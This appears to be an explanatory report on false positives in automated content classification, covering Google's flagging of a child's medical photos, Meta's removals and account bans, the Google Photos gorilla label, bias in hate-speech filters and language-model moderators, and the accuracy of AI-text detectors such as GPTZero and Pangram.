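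Human review didn't correct the error either. At Google, a moderator checks flagged photographs before the company reports them. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told The New York Times that the company had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers would understand conditions that might appear in medical photographs. She said the reviewers hadn't detected a rash or redness in Mark's pictures. But his son's symptom was swelling, and reviewers who look for signs of illness are still trying to infer a photograph's purpose from the image alone. The Times reporter, who saw the pictures, thought the decision to flag them was understandable.

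Lilley also said a later review of the account found a video, six months older, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but thought it was probably a private moment with his wife and son. How the video should be judged also depends on who the people in it are.

Giving reviewers more context reduces users' privacy. The digital rights group EFF objects that Google's employees looked through Mark's entire collection of family photographs. To find the nurse's request, they would have needed access to the family's medical messages as well. Mark supplied the explanation himself in his first appeal. Google had some reason not to rely on it, since an abuser could invent the same story, but that is a poor reason to disregard a police report.

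Google stood by its decisions in both cases. A company can set stricter rules than the criminal law, but Google's reviewers were supposed to apply the federal definition of abuse material. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, agreed with the police that medical images don't meet that definition.

Two cases don't show how often the classifier makes this mistake. The clearing house reported alerting authorities to over 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. This suggests that finding new images is valuable, but the total includes Mark's and Cassio's sons.

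### A breast-cancer post in Brazil

A classifier can miss an image's purpose even when it is written on the image. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image with a Portuguese title about the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity flagged the post, and Instagram removed it automatically.

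The classifier correctly detected nudity in the image. Meta, then called Facebook, bans most pictures of uncovered female nipples but expressly allows them for breast-cancer awareness. The error was removing the image without checking whether that exception applied. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, found in its January 2021 decision *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that the automated systems had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" at the top left of the image. The decision doesn't establish whether the software couldn't read Portuguese text in pictures or read it but gave it too little weight.

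Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board chose the case and more than a month after the October awareness campaign ended. Facebook admitted the mistake and argued that the Board should drop the case as a result. It also argued that it didn't matter whether a person or a machine had removed the post. The Board disagreed. The user had already appealed without success, and Facebook learned of the error only through the Board. The Board also pointed out that Facebook's rules treat male and female nipples differently, so enforcement mistakes mainly affect women.

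This kind of failure is easier to fix than Mark's because better software can identify the purpose from the image. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that Instagram improved its detection of breast-cancer text in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send an extra 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. Meta doesn't say how many of these the reviewers allowed. Human review is sensible because anyone can write "breast cancer" on a pornographic picture. Mark's photographs had no caption, and his reviewers had no more information than the classifier did.

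### The account bans of 2025

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often for child sexual exploitation. Over 500 of them contacted the BBC, according to its report *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One, a 21-year-old in Texas, wondered whether the cause was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, because they look a little younger than they are. Meta hadn't told her which post broke the rules. Instagram restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case.

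Instagram banned a former teacher in London in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July with an apology, then banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about him.

The number of complaints isn't a count of errors, because people whom Meta had rightly banned might also complain. The reversals are better evidence, and the BBC says Meta often overturned bans that the BBC had asked about. It is much less certain that an image classifier caused the bans, since some were for other offences, such as breaking cybersecurity rules. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, found that a rule change in July allowed Meta to disable accounts merely for liking or saving child abuse content. That change came too late to explain the spring bans, but it shows that a ban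 need not depend on a user's own pictures.

Meta's admissions varied by place. In June its spokesman Andy Stone acknowledged "a technical error that impacted some Facebook Groups" (Malay Mail, 2025), and the BBC says the company denied any wider problem. In South Korea, however, Meta conceded that its AI moderation tools might have enforced the rules excessively (Lee, 2025, *Meta admits possible AI overreach in South Korean account bans*). By July its Korean branch had also acknowledged a technical error (Moon, 2025, *Meta faces backlash in South Korea over mysterious account bans*). Neither account specifies the error.

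South Korea's media regulator opened a formal investigation in February 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Media watchdog launches probe into Instagram's deactivation of Korean accounts in 2025* (2026) reports that the regulator will examine whether Instagram broke the telecommunications act and whether it gave users proper support. The regulator could impose fines, but no outcome is known.

In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about an account ban, upholding a ban over threats against a journalist. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) also describes more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. The Board called for human review of borderline cases and for appeals in which users can give written reasons. A parent could then mention a doctor's appointment, although Mark's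 case shows that this helps only if the reviewer is willing to act on it.

### How many removals are wrong

In 2021 the Oversight Board asked Facebook to audit a representative sample of its automated removals. Meta now publishes a global estimate of precision, the share of removed posts that broke its rules. The estimate comes from samples and covers decisions by both software and human reviewers (Meta, *Precision*, 2025).

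| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | over 90% | over 87% |
| End of first half of 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

The first row comes from Social Media Today, quoting Meta, and the second from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in 12 was therefore still a mistake in 2026. Meta also wrote in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that less than 0.1% of all content had been "removed incorrectly". Both figures can be true because the second is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which Meta left alone. Meta estimated over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than 570,000 a day in total, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

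Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

Social Media Today objects that a company that removes less content will naturally make fewer mistakes, which is a good objection to the raw count of mistakes. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, doesn't automatically rise when removals fall, but Meta could raise it by removing only the clearest cases and leaving more harmful posts online. The published averages also combine many kinds of content and don't count mistaken account bans, so they could stay above 90% even if Meta were wrong about a large share of the people it accused of child exploitation.

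Moderation seems much worse when judged by independent appeals. Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* (2025) describes the work of Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act. Nearly two-thirds of the users who won did so because the platform hadn't provided the disputed post, so those wins aren't evidence that the removals were wrong. Courthouse News reports that when platforms did provide the post, users won about half the time.

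Half of appeals can succeed even when 91% of removals are correct. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only 5% of the others do, the appeals centre receives about 45 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones.

### Google Photos and the gorilla label

The most notorious mistake in photo labelling came to light in 2015, when Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Anyone could see from the pictures that they showed people, so the mistake was not caused by missing information about what the photos were for.

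Two former Google employees told The New York Times why Google Photos had labelled Black people as gorillas (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). They said that the training collection had too few photographs of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Their account is plausible, though it is not a published analysis. If the error affected one in 1,000 photographs of Black people, testers with 300 such photographs would have only a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with over 99% for testers with 5,000. Years later, testing caught a similar mistake in Google's Nest security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals. Google fixed it before the product reached users, according to a person familiar with the incident.

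Google said it had diversified its image collections, but it also stopped Google Photos from using the "gorilla" label at all. This prevented false matches but also kept the app from finding real gorillas. When The New York Times tested the app in 2023 with 44 images, the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's photo app had the same gap. Google Lens, which searches the web with a picture, wouldn't name a gorilla but returned photographs of other gorillas, so Google's software could probably recognise one.

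Google told the newspaper that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, had supported removing it, "at least for a while". The rule for weighing errors in a car's braking also supports removing it. If insulting a person is a million times as bad as failing to find a gorilla, the app should use the label only when the label is more than 99.9999% likely to be right. No ordinary test can show that a score is that reliable.

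It is unclear whether the block is still in place. The Museum of Failure's *Google Photos*, an undated page, says it is, but cites the 2023 article rather than a test of its own. Google has since added a search based on its Gemini models, and Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that users will get a switch to return to the classic version. The 2023 test covers only the classic version, and the Gemini version may handle searches for gorillas differently.

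## Hate-speech filters

Blocking a single word, as Google did with the label "gorilla", is also the simplest way to filter text, but hateful and harmless posts often contain the same words. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate-speech filters, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. By this definition, a sentence that calls immigrants scum is hateful when used as an insult but not when quoted by someone objecting to it. To label a post correctly, a filter may need information about who is speaking, who the target is, whether the words are a quotation and what the post replies to.

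### Word lists, trained classifiers and written policies

A word list flags every post that contains a listed word or phrase. It is fast and easy to understand, but it treats "We fought hard for queer rights" the same as an insult that uses "queer".

A trained classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. It can use combinations of words, so it can learn that swearing is often friendly. It also learns the mistakes of the labellers, who, like the classifier, may have seen only the text.

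The newest filters are language models that follow a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to them as Google retires Perspective, a widely used service that scores how toxic a comment is. Many of these models take their policy from the prompt, so the operator can change it without retraining. Others, such as Meta's LlamaGuard 3, apply categories they learned in training.

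| | Word list | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | No | Only hints in the wording, such as dialect | Only if the operator adds it to the prompt |
| Target | Only if the list includes names of groups | Often, from the wording | Usually, from the sentence |
| Quotation | No | If the training comments had enough examples | Usually, but it may flag the post anyway |
| Thread | No | Only if developers trained it on threads | Only if the operator adds it to the prompt |

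Language models could therefore use far more context than the older filters, but operators and researchers often give them one post at a time.

### "Merciless Indian Savages"

In the run-up to the Fourth of July in 2018, the Liberty County Vindicator, a small Texas newspaper, serialised the Declaration of Independence in 12 Facebook posts. The tenth, due on 2 July, contained paragraphs 27 to 31, which accuse King George III of inciting "the merciless Indian Savages" against the colonists. Facebook flagged only this post, notifying the newspaper that it broke the rules on hate speech. It restored the post on 3 July and apologised.

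Facebook confirmed that it had made a mistake, but most of the explanation comes from the newspaper. Its managing editor, Casey Stinnett, called the removal "an automated action" and thought any human reviewer would have allowed the post (McCarthy, 2018, *Did Facebook remove, censor the Declaration of Independence?*). The Facebook spokesperson McCarthy quotes didn't say whether software or a person had made the decision.

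Stinnett also suspected that "Indian Savages" was the trigger, but said the newspaper "cannot be certain", according to TheWrap's *Facebook Blocked*. Snopes reports that a Facebook spokesperson confirmed his suspicion by email. This is the best evidence that the phrase was the trigger, but Snopes paraphrases the email, so it is less clear whether the spokesperson also confirmed that an algorithm was responsible.

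Automation is still the more likely explanation. Snopes writes that the post never appeared on the newspaper's page. If so, no reader could have reported it. In its apology, however, Facebook said it had "removed" the post.

The post itself contained the missing context, since it opened with an invitation to read through the Declaration and a note that this was part 10. If software made the decision, it either didn't process those lines or gave them too little weight. Even critics of the removal called the phrase racist. The mistake was to treat a quotation from 1776 as the newspaper's own abuse. Such context isn't always reliable, though, because anyone can claim to be quoting a historical document, just as anyone can write "breast cancer" on a picture.

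### Black against white in chess

On 28 June 2020 YouTube blocked Agadmator's Chess Channel while its owner, Antonio Radić, was presenting a podcast about the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. YouTube cited "harmful and dangerous" content, gave no further reason and restored the channel within 24 hours. Radić speculated that the cause was a reference to "black against white".

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether hate-speech classifiers make this kind of mistake. They ran two classifiers on 681,995 comments they had collected from 8,818 videos on five chess channels, including Radić's. One classifier was trained on tweets, and the other on labelled sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) collected and labelled those sentences in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*.

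| | Twitter classifier | Stormfront classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Flags that were wrong (100 checked for each) | 87% | 82% |
| Flags that were right | 5% | 15% |
| Unclear | 8% | 3% |

In a larger sample of 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged, 82.4% were harmless, including one that began "White's attack on Black is brutal". The paper calls 82.4% a high false positive rate, but a false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that are flagged, and the Twitter classifier's was only about 1.1%. It flagged about 8,500 comments, and if 87% of those flags were wrong, it flagged roughly 7,400 harmless comments out of some 680,000.

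By the same arithmetic, the Twitter classifier found only about 430 hateful comments, or 0.06% of the total. With a base rate that low, such a classifier will produce mostly false alarms whatever people are discussing, which makes it harder to blame chess vocabulary for all the errors. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that words such as "black", "white" and "attack" may have triggered the classifiers, which is plausible given the examples. They could have tested this by replacing the colours in the flagged comments with "red" and "blue", a swap that can expose a proxy feature, or by running the classifiers on comments about another topic, such as gardening.

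The words "black" and "white" seem to have an unusual meaning in chess comments. A word-association model trained on these comments completed "black is to slave as white is to" with "slave", whereas models trained on comments from the YouTube channels of Fox News and CNN gave "slavemaster". A classifier trained on discussions of race would therefore encounter a concept shift on a chess channel.

The link between the experiment and the suspension is only a hypothesis. Neither classifier was YouTube's, and the researchers tested them on written comments, while Radić was speaking in a video. YouTube also didn't mention race or hate speech in its stated reason.

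### Dialect and the people who label it

A classifier can also mistake a group's dialect for abuse. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the second sentence means the same in African American English and its speakers don't find it toxic. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and traces the problem to the labels in the training data.

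"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. In both, tweets with wording typical of African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive". The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

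Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because the first classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. The difference is probably because most of the African American English tweets already had the label "offensive". The 46.3% also doesn't apply to ordinary conversation, because that collection came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate-speech database.

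In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone. Workers who saw only the text answered yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. The figure was 33.1% among workers told the likely dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. At least part of the bias therefore arose because labellers lacked information about the speaker. About three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, so a different group might have given different answers.

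*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. The labellers' beliefs matter too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs than to other people's ratings.

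*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. On average, they matched human preferences 4% less often for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English. Reward models aren't moderation filters, so this shows only that dialect can still cause errors in newer systems.

### Quotation, negation and reclaimed slurs

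HateCheck contains 3,728 short test cases that cover 29 abilities a filter should have. Röttger and colleagues chose these abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Many of the harmless cases differ from a hateful one by only a few words. For example, the harmless sentence "No Muslim deserves to die" contains most of the words of a threat.

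In December 2020 and January 2021, they tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. They also used BERT, an early language model, to train two classifiers on the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had examined. The table shows the share of cases each system got wrong.

| | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
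| Negated hate ("No ... deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| All hateful cases (missed) | 24.5% | 34.5% | 10.5% | 91.0% |

Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride or affection. The systems flagged most of these uses, yet correctly left at least 98% of harmless swearing unflagged. They had evidently learned to recognize harmless uses of swear words but not of slurs. SiftNinja did well on quotation and negation mainly because it flagged so little, and it missed nine out of ten hateful cases.

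HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and come without a surrounding thread or any information about the author. A filter that fails on them has a clear weakness, but one that passes may still do badly on real conversations.

### Language models on the same tests

Newer language models don't always do better. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran three of them on HateCheck with different definitions of hate speech and averaged the errors. Llama-3 misclassified 71% of the reclaimed slurs and 94% of the quoted hate, the latter a worse result than Perspective's in 2020. It did much better than Perspective on negated hate, misclassifying 37%.

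Some models from autumn 2026 make far fewer mistakes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four from Chinese developers in September. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases they got right, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored lowest and wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 cases of quoted hate (16%). HateCheck's sentences have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would inflate these scores.

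MiniMax flagged the posts even though its explanations mentioned that the hateful words were a quotation. It had apparently recognised the context and applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's. It stated a confidence of 90% or more for 84% of all its errors on HateCheck, so sending only its less confident answers to a person would catch few of these errors. Stated confidence was a better guide to errors in two of the other models, DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

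All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such abuse as non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group. These errors reflect different definitions of hate speech rather than missing context.

Reclaimed slurs in real posts remain much harder to classify. Chance and Chang used 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. They tested eight language models, mostly from 2024, and measured agreement with the community's majority label using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over all three slurs, the models' kappa scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every model scored below zero. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every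 reclaimed use as harmful.

Part of the disagreement may come from missing information about the writer. The community members were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 judged only whether the text was harmful. WildGuard was also designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, so its result is weak evidence of how a social network's own filter would perform.

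### What a written policy can change

Clarifying a classifier's policy needs no new training data, but it had mixed results when Chance and Chang tested it. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. With ShieldGemma, they added a sentence saying that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. The model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of reclaimed uses it recognised, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the added sentence also lowered the scores it gave both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. According to Chance and Chang, the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart, so it was more likely to miss real abuse.

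Wang and Song found that a model can also apply a definition too literally. They compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For example, it labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but treated the same sentence about women as dislike of an individual.

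The researchers then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women shrank to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. For immigrants it grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and the model's explanations gave that omission as the reason for allowing 13 sentences it had previously flagged. The errors changed as these explanations would predict, although a model's explanation isn't always a reliable account of how it reached its answer.

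### Why platforms automate, and the cost of a looser filter

The platforms' main argument for automation is scale. In 2018 Facebook had 2.2 billion users and received millions of reports a week, according to *Facebook Reportedly Apologizes After Flagging the Declaration of Independence as Hate Speech* (Kelleher, 2018). TheWrap reports that Facebook had more than 10,000 moderators. If one user in ten had posted once a day, each of 10,000 moderators would have had to check 22,000 posts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 1.3 seconds.

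Instead of using a filter, moderators could check only reported posts, but then a user has to read the abuse before anyone can remove it. A filter can block a threat before its target sees it. It also spares moderators from reading some of the worst material, although the ambiguous posts they still have to judge can be unpleasant too.

These are good reasons to use filters, but they don't settle how strict a filter should be. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error in five open systems. The harmless cases, from HateCheck, were mostly ones that resemble hate speech, so the systems would flag a much smaller share of ordinary posts. The hateful cases contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. These are the results for English:

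| System | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The last three are language models designed to check requests to chatbots, so this wasn't their intended task. Sabadin and Harding also work for a company that builds safety systems, but the models and test sentences are public, so others can repeat the measurements.

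When the researchers restored some very common words to the word list, it missed less implicit hate (45.7%) but flagged more harmless cases (70.2%). A better model can reduce both errors, as the large version of Qwen3Guard did compared with the small one. But with any given model, raising the threshold to protect harmless posts will usually let more abuse through.

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 harmless posts and 100 hateful ones like those in the test. PolyGuard would flag about 607 of the harmless posts and miss one hateful post. The large Qwen3Guard would flag about 262 and miss nine. Whether flagging about 345 fewer harmless posts justifies missing eight more hateful ones depends on what happens to a flagged post and how dangerous the missed ones are.

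The balance between flagging harmless posts and missing hateful ones also differs between languages. The large version of Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in romanized Hindi. Loosening the filter to protect harmless English posts could leave speakers of these languages even less protected.

Missed abuse can have grave consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned assessment that concluded the company hadn't done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that found Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Amnesty also found that Meta's algorithms had amplified such posts, so the harm didn't come from weak filters alone.

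## Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text has to infer how a text was produced, whereas a hate-speech filter classifies what a post means. The detector's task is difficult because a person and a language model can write exactly the same words. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives the extreme example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers. No detector can tell who wrote it, because the correct list is always the same. Essays vary more, but the best evidence of who wrote one, such as the student's drafts and notes, is usually outside the text.

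### Perplexity and burstiness

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. For each word, the model computes a probability from the words before it. If the $N$ words of a text have the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every word a probability of 0.5, and 20 if it gives every word a probability of 0.05. A perplexity of 20 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely words each time. "I'd like a cup of coffee" has a low perplexity, while Ars Technica's example "I'd like a cup of spiders" has a much higher one.

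Chatbots mostly produce words that a language model rates as likely, and people use unlikely words more often. Early detectors therefore treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

*Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (Emi, 2025) defines burstiness as the change in perplexity over the course of a text, so a text can be bursty even if its sentences are all the same length. Suppose two texts each have four sentences of equal length. Every sentence in the first has a perplexity of 10, while those in the second have perplexities of 4, 25, 4 and 25. Both texts have an overall perplexity of 10, but the second is burstier, so a detector that uses burstiness would rate it as more likely to be human-written.

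Some detectors measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Emi works for Pangram, which sells a different kind of detector, but he concedes that this method works some of the time. When he measured restaurant reviews with GPT-2, an older language model, the AI-written ones were predictable throughout, while the human ones contained occasional surprises. He also points out that perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. Developers of closed chatbots don't always release word probabilities, so a detector may have to use those of a model that didn't write the text.

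### Why the Constitution looked machine-written

In April 2023, a screenshot that spread online showed GPTZero rating part of the US Constitution as "likely to be written entirely by AI". Another detector, ZeroGPT, also labelled the text as AI-generated, while OpenAI's detector rated it unclear. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, told Ars Technica that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the training data of many language models, so the models learn to generate similar text. If a model has almost memorised a passage and gives each word a probability of 0.95, the passage's perplexity is only about 1.05.

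Emi found the same pattern in the Declaration of Independence. GPT-2 predicted the whole document well, and it did best on the first sentence, which is the most widely reproduced. This supports Tian's explanation, because the formal style of the period can't easily account for a difference within one document.

The detector lacked the context that the Constitution is a famous document from 1787. A person who recognises the text knows that no chatbot wrote it. Its fame made the detector's error more likely, because the text appears thousands of times in a model's training data, which makes its words predictable. This isn't true of a new essay, so the case is weak evidence about students' essays.

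### Non-native writers and the detectors of 2023

Ordinary writing can also be predictable, especially when the writer has a limited vocabulary. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, in March 2023. They used 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (about age 13). The TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

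The two groups differed in more than their first language, including their age and essay topics. The researchers therefore also had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's and simplify those in the American essays.

| Essays | Flagged as AI, original wording | Flagged as AI, changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.2% | 11.8% (richer vocabulary) |
| American eighth-graders | 5.2% | 56.7% (simpler vocabulary) |

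These are averages over the seven detectors. Far fewer of the TOEFL essays were flagged after the change, even though they were entirely human-written before it and partly AI-written after it. The detectors were evidently treating simple vocabulary as a sign of AI writing.

The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 original TOEFL essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them. A teacher who tried detectors until one flagged an essay could have accused almost any of these writers of using AI.

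Richer wording also made AI-written text harder to detect. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in more literary language, the highest detection rate among the detectors fell from 100% to 13%.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2. Their results are good evidence of a serious bias in the detectors of early 2023, but they provide little evidence about products that work differently.

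### Training on pairs of texts

OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, was a language model trained on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a human and one by an AI. On a set of deliberately difficult English texts, it caught only 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI warned that the detector would sometimes label human writing as AI-written "incorrectly but confidently", and that it could be extremely confident in a wrong answer about text very different from its training data. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy".

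Newer detectors also learn from pairs. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company does this:

1. Collect human texts from before chatbots were common. Pangram's pool has about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier.
2. Have language models write a "mirror" of some of these texts, with matching content, and train a first classifier on the pairs.
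3. Run this classifier on the rest of the human texts and pick out those it wrongly flags.
4. Add these difficult texts and new mirrors of them to the training data, and train the classifier again.

*DAMAGE* (2025) gives examples of the prompts used to generate mirrors, which are AI-written texts matched to human originals. For a customer review, the language model receives the name of the business, the star rating and the length of the original. For a student's essay, it first suggests a title for the original and then writes a new essay with that title. Without such matching, a classifier could learn to separate human from AI-written texts by topic or length.

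Emi and Spero credit the improvement in detectors to the repeated search for mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a language learner's formulaic essay as AI-written. The essay goes back into training with the label "human", next to an AI-written essay that may be just as formulaic, so the classifier has to find some other difference between them. Pairing human and AI texts can't explain the improvement alone, since OpenAI's detector had used it too.

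Emi and Spero report no false positives on Liang's TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of training, and a rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates learning English. They put GPTZero's rate on the TOEFL essays at 7.7% after an update. These are a vendor's figures for its own classifier and a competitor's. An unfamiliar kind of writing can still cause extra false positives. In the same paper, when the company left all emails out of training, its classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron. After training on other Enron emails, it made no errors on a test set of 1,000.

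Outsiders disagree about how GPTZero works now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says it relies on perplexity and burstiness. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural network trained on human and AI-written texts, citing a 2026 paper co-written by Tian. If the second description is right, the old objections to perplexity no longer apply directly to GPTZero.

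### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages written by four language models. The human passages included news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest.

Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, included 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark. All these tests found few human texts wrongly flagged:

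| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | – |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0% | 0% | – |

RoBERTa wrongly flagged 95% of the human-written passages at the same threshold, so a free detector can be useless even when the best commercial ones are accurate.

A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because several passages came from each author. Vendors may also have trained their detectors on some of the public texts in these tests. Results can vary by genre. In the Epoch AI test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 errors were on fiction, where it wrongly flagged 10% of the passages.

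GPTZero made few errors in the 2025 test, but they were confident. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% whether Jabarian and Imas set the threshold at 0.1 or 0.9, so nearly all the human texts it flagged had scores of at least 0.9. Raising the threshold within that range would have cleared almost none of them.

The evidence closest to students' work comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which used college applications submitted before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled these essays "AI". But both can also label a text "mixed", and GPTZero's false-positive rate was about ten times as high when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and accepted low-confidence answers. A college that treats every label except "human" as proof of cheating would therefore accuse many more innocent applicants.

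Short texts are harder to classify. Among passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts as AI-written, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. GPTZero also missed 20% of the short restaurant reviews written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 7% for Pangram. Originality.ai returned an error for some of these passages because they were too short, which is safer than guessing.

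### Vendors' claims

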